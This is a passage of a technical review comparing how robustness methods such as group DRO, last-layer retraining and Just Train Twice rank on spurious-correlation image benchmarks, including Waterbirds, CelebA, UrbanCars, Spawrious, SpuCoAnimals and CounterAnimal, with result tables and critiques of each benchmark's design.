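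High average accuracy on CelebA doesn't ensure high accuracy on blond men, the worst group. The test set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set, so average accuracy measures performance on familiar data. In the results from Yang and colleagues, the six methods with the highest average accuracy (94.5% to 95.4%) all scored between 57% and 65% on the worst group. The eight methods that scored above 85% on the worst group had lower averages, between 91.2% and 92.7%.

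A line for a whole dataset can also hide failures on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched benchmarks for test images on which better models did worse. They found large sets of them, sometimes more than half of the test data, with correlations as low as −0.9. When they added the remaining images, the line sloped upward again. Such a search will always find some images that fit by chance, so a correlation of −0.9 is weak evidence on its own. They also report that the images in each set have recognisable things in common, which is stronger evidence. If that holds for PACS or VLCS, researchers could get a better test from the existing images by scoring such sets separately.

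A benchmark isn't necessarily good just because it lacks a linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy this correlation. VLCS has many ambiguous labels, so a weak correlation there could come from the labels rather than a misleading cue.

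*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) interprets earlier results to suggest why specialised methods lead on Waterbirds and CelebA but not in DomainBed. The misleading cue in the first two is simple and changes strongly between groups, so a method with group labels can find it easily. The shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtler and involve many features at once. In the paper's experiments on Coloured MNIST, how much a specialised method could gain over ERM also depended on the amount of training data. With 500 training images, ERM was 13 points less accurate on new data than a model trained on grey digits, which had no colour to rely on. With 2,000 images, the gap was 3 points.

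## Does a method's lead survive when the dataset is changed?

When methods rank differently on two datasets, as Bell and colleagues found, it is hard to tell which of the many differences between the datasets is responsible. Changing one thing about Waterbirds or CelebA and rerunning the same methods gives a clearer answer. Researchers have varied the strength of the misleading cue and the kind of image in the smallest group. Others have built new datasets to fix particular faults in the old ones.

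### A weaker or stronger cue

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, made six versions of each dataset. The percentage in the table below is, for Waterbirds, the share of each kind of bird shown on its usual background and, for CelebA, the share of blond people who are women. About half of the non-blond people are women in every version of CelebA. All the training sets have equal numbers of examples from the two classes.

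The paper's own method, loss-based reweighting, refits the last layer without group labels. It runs an ERM model on a held-out fifth of the training data. It then picks, from each class, equal numbers of images the model classified correctly with low loss and images it misclassified with high loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and method | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
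| Waterbirds: ERM | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| Waterbirds: last-layer retraining | 91.6% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| Waterbirds: loss-based reweighting | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| CelebA: ERM | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.2% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| CelebA: last-layer retraining | 74.5% | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 80.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA: loss-based reweighting | 83.9% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 84.6% | 82.8% |

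On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining leads ERM by 7 points at 70% and by 53 points at 100%, mostly because ERM does so much worse at 100%. The ranking also changes, with loss-based reweighting 5 points behind ERM at 70% but first at 100%. When the cue is weak, ERM makes many of its mistakes for other reasons, such as a blurred bird, so its mistakes don't reliably identify images from the minority groups. Loss-based reweighting leads last-layer retraining by 3 points at 100%, but this is only about one and a half standard errors if waterbirds on land are the worst group for both methods.

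The "100%" applies only to the data used to train the network. For the 99% and 100% versions, Ghaznavi and colleagues kept the last-layer data at about 95%, because refitting needs some minority images. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining therefore still had 11 waterbirds on land and 33 landbirds on water, enough for a balanced set of 44 images. On CelebA it had 243 blond men. ERM was trained on no minority images, so its fall to 30.3% and last-layer retraining's much smaller fall come from different data. The result still supports the earlier evidence that a pretrained network can have good features for birds even if it is never trained on a mismatched background.

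As the correlation rises from 70% to 100%, the Waterbirds training set also shrinks from 2,470 images to 1,730, and the number of waterbirds on land falls from 370 to none. Some of ERM's decline could come from having fewer examples rather than from the stronger correlation.

The CelebA counts are harder to explain, because the 70% version lists 9,805 blond men across its two training parts, but all of CelebA contains only 1,749. Either the researchers repeated images or the counts are wrong. Repetition would help explain why ERM scores almost the same at 70%, 80% and 90%, since extra copies add no new faces.

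*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a second comparison, in which a stronger cue reduced a method's lead over ERM instead. When the share of Waterbirds training images whose background matches the bird rose from 95% to 100%, ERM fell from 64.9% to 46.4% and Just Train Twice fell from 86.4% to 61.3%, so the lead of Just Train Twice shrank from 21.5 points to 14.9. Just Train Twice works by finding training images on which the cue misleads, and at 100% there are none.

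Last-layer retraining improved on ERM much less when the cue was weak, so results on the standard Waterbirds may overstate how much it helps on datasets with milder cues. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern in *Towards Real World Debiasing* about benchmarks deliberately built with severe biases.

### A change inside the smallest group

Jo and colleagues altered Waterbirds and CelebA so that the smallest group contains different kinds of images in training and in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard and altered datasets. LISA is the method that blends images to break the link between label and attribute.

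| Method | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, altered | CelebA, standard | CelebA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3 ± 0.3 | 84.4 ± 4.6 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 11.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 50.3 ± 3.5 |
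| LISA | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 79.1 ± 1.8 | 89.3 ± 1.1 | 60.6 ± 1.1 |

On CelebA, progressive data expansion falls from first place to fourth, and group DRO loses almost 30 points. On Waterbirds, five methods that had scored within 1.6 points of each other now span almost 15. The top two Waterbirds scores rise, but this is misleading because the altered version also has corrected species labels. Compared with their scores on the standard dataset with the same corrections, group DRO loses 2.4 points and the method from Jo's team loses 1.4.

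Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for every mixture of the groups only if the images within each group keep the same distribution $P_g$, and the altered test sets change that distribution. Suppose a tenth of the blond men in a test set wear glasses. A model with 90% accuracy on the whole group could be wrong about every one of them, and its accuracy on a test set with only those men would then be 0%.

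To allow for such changes, Jo's team train the model on slightly altered features. If $z(x)$ is the network's internal representation of an image $x$, $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$, and $\beta_g$ the group's weight, they minimise

$$\max_{\beta}\ \sum_g \beta_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\!\left[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z', y)\right].$$

The inner maximum moves each image's features, up to a fixed distance, in the direction that increases the loss most. Small groups get a larger distance, and in Waterbirds it is almost eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With $\epsilon = 0$, the method is group DRO.

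Jo's team designed both the method and the tests on which it wins, so others need to confirm the size of its lead. The CelebA test is also small, because few of CelebA's blond men wear glasses. If the altered test set had 150 of them, the standard error at 60% accuracy would be 4 points. Group DRO's 30-point fall is far too large to be chance, but the order of the three methods that scored between 56% and 61% is uncertain.

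The alteration also adds a misleading cue to the training data. Since no blond man in training wears glasses, every man with glasses is labelled "not blond". Group DRO has no group label for glasses, so it can't correct for this directly. Part of its drop may come from learning this cue rather than from unfamiliar faces.

### UrbanCars: two misleading cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) because Waterbirds has only one deliberate cue, while ordinary photographs contain many. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a car pasted onto a street or a rural scene, with a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow, to its right.

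In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object.

The next table gives accuracy calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. "Usual mix" weights the groups as in training.

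| Method and group labels | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group subsampling, both cues labelled | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
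| Last-layer retraining, both cues labelled | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When group DRO has labels for only one cue, it relies less on that cue and more on the other. For instance, when only the object is misleading, group DRO with background labels does 17 points worse than ERM. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole. The comparison is fair, although group DRO with either set of labels still beats ERM by at least 11 points when both cues are misleading.

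Last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, but on this dataset it scores 31 points lower when both cues are misleading, even when it is given every label. Group subsampling comes closer to group DRO, but its ordinary accuracy is 26 points lower than ERM's.

The cue that Just Train Twice favors depends on when its first model stops training. After one pass through the data, 82.6% of ERM's predictions agree with the background, so Just Train Twice corrects mainly for the background and relies more on the object than ERM does. After two passes, agreement falls to 71.2% and the first model relies more on the object. If training stops there, Just Train Twice corrects mainly for the object and relies more on the background than ERM does.

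Mitchell and colleagues list 76.9% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for SPARE, a method that identifies early in training which images mislead the model and changes how often it samples them. They list 75.2% for Group DRO, 55.8% for Just Train Twice and 28.4% for ERM. These three figures equal the "both mislead" accuracies from Li's team, which cover city and country cars together, so accuracy on the worse of the two could be lower.

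UrbanCars shares some weaknesses with Waterbirds. It has two classes, its pictures are cut-outs on new backgrounds, and its cues are easy to separate. Li and colleagues' method reaches 90.8% when both cues are misleading, but it trains on pictures with swapped backgrounds and objects, so the user must know what the cues are and how to change them.

Li's team also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet, where many "carton" training images have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Real photographs can therefore contain strong misleading cues that have no group label.

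### Spawrious: backgrounds that change places

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) argues that Waterbirds and CelebA are nearly solved, since group DRO gets about 90% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. It also criticises both datasets for having two unbalanced classes, and points out that DomainBed's photo and drawing datasets have no deliberate misleading cue. The Spawrious benchmark has 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds in six places, with the same number for each breed. It combines a misleading cue with a test domain not seen in training.

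There are two kinds of task, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version:

- **One-to-one:** Each breed has its own usual background in training. In the easy version, 97% of bulldogs in one training domain and 87% in the other are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on dirt, where most labradors were in training.
- **Many-to-many:** Two breeds share two backgrounds. In the easy version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in a jungle, while labradors and corgis appear only in snow or on a beach. In the test set, the two pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds.

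Each average below is the mean accuracy across the three versions of a task, all with a ResNet-50. The results for the first three methods come from Lynch and colleagues, and the rest come from a longer list of the benchmark's results reproduced by Mitchell and colleagues.

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.8% | 67.3% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 71.5% |
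| Just Train Twice | 88.3% | 65.8% |
| LISA | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| Mixup | 82.3% | 79.4% |

Just Train Twice is far ahead of ERM on the first task and level with it on the second, probably because the one-to-one training sets contain some dogs away from their usual background, while the many-to-many sets contain none. CORAL had a small lead over ERM on PACS and has a larger one here. Group DRO's modest result isn't comparable with its Waterbirds score because the DomainBed version used here treats the two training domains as its groups, rather than the combinations of breed and background.

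The many-to-many task is hard for any training method. A model could use the background to narrow the choice to two breeds, and the dog's appearance only to decide between them. It would then classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Comparing the two training domains doesn't help, because each background goes with the same two breeds in both. Success therefore depends on which features the network already tends to use, which makes pretraining especially important.

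The choice of network can also change the ranking. MMD-AAE, which uses an autoencoder to make features similar across domains, ranked first of six methods with a ResNet-18, at 71.9%. With a ResNet-50 it got 70.2%, the same as ERM.

Spawrious also has new faults. Its pictures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, and the filter checks whether an automatic caption contains a word such as "dog", so a picture of the wrong breed could pass. Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard versions by how well ERM did on them, so the hard versions were partly selected for ERM's poor performance.

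Their main score is average accuracy, which hides low accuracy on individual groups. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Just Train Twice averages 66.6% on the hard many-to-many version but gets only 45.2% on its worst group.

### SpuCoAnimals: real photographs from ImageNet

SpuCo, a software package that Joshi and colleagues released in 2023, includes the dataset SpuCoAnimals. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so its birds aren't pasted onto backgrounds as they are in Waterbirds. It has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), each with two kinds of background.

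The known methods keep their order on it, but at a high price. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports these results:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3 ± 4.1 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| Group DRO | 50.7 ± 4.2 | 36.7 ± 0.6 |
| Balancing by group | 49.9 ± 1.4 | 41.1 ± 2.7 |

As on Waterbirds, both methods that use group labels beat ERM by a wide margin, and simple balancing does at least as well as group DRO. But they lose about 30 points of average accuracy, and even the better one misclassifies more than half of the images in its worst group. A method's 90% score on Waterbirds therefore poorly predicts how well it will do on real photographs with several classes.

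The main weakness of SpuCoAnimals is that its photographs come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on them, with labels as specific as the breed of dog. To avoid this overlap, researchers have to start from random weights or from a network pretrained on other data. Some also use only part of the dataset. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), for example, tests its method only on the big and small dogs.

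### CounterAnimal: a test for image-text models

Researchers made Waterbirds, CelebA, PACS and VLCS to test models that learn from labelled images, but CLIP learns from captioned web images and may pick up different cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that tests built around the faults of ImageNet models can therefore make CLIP look more robust than it is. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, groups unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature site iNaturalist by whether the background is common for the animal, such as snow for a polar bear, or uncommon, such as grass.

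CounterAnimal mainly compares pretrained models, so it has no standard ranking of methods such as group DRO and last-layer retraining. It was also designed to reveal CLIP's reliance on background cues, so a low score doesn't indicate how often CLIP fails on ordinary animal pictures.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that accuracy doesn't prove whether a model used the animal or the background, even when the backgrounds are uncommon. Lower accuracy on photographs of polar bears on grass, for example, could also come from differences in distance, pose or lighting. CelebA has the same problem because its groups also come from existing photographs. The paper introduces COVAR, a dataset with controlled variants of its images, and uses it to test 18 versions of CLIP.

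Researchers have nevertheless taken up CounterAnimal quickly, and some have turned it into a test of training methods. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses it alongside Waterbirds and UrbanCars. *SwordBench* (2026) trains on the common backgrounds and tests on the uncommon ones. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) takes pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains on each animal in only one setting. The test set reverses the settings, as in the 100% version of Waterbirds but with real photographs.

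Two benchmarks from 2025 move further from the original design. *Corner Cases* varies the size and position of objects in ImageNet pictures, and finds that last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice help little on the hardest groups. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests models that answer questions about images, and is not limited to one task and a cue known in advance. The best model it tested scored 37.9%.
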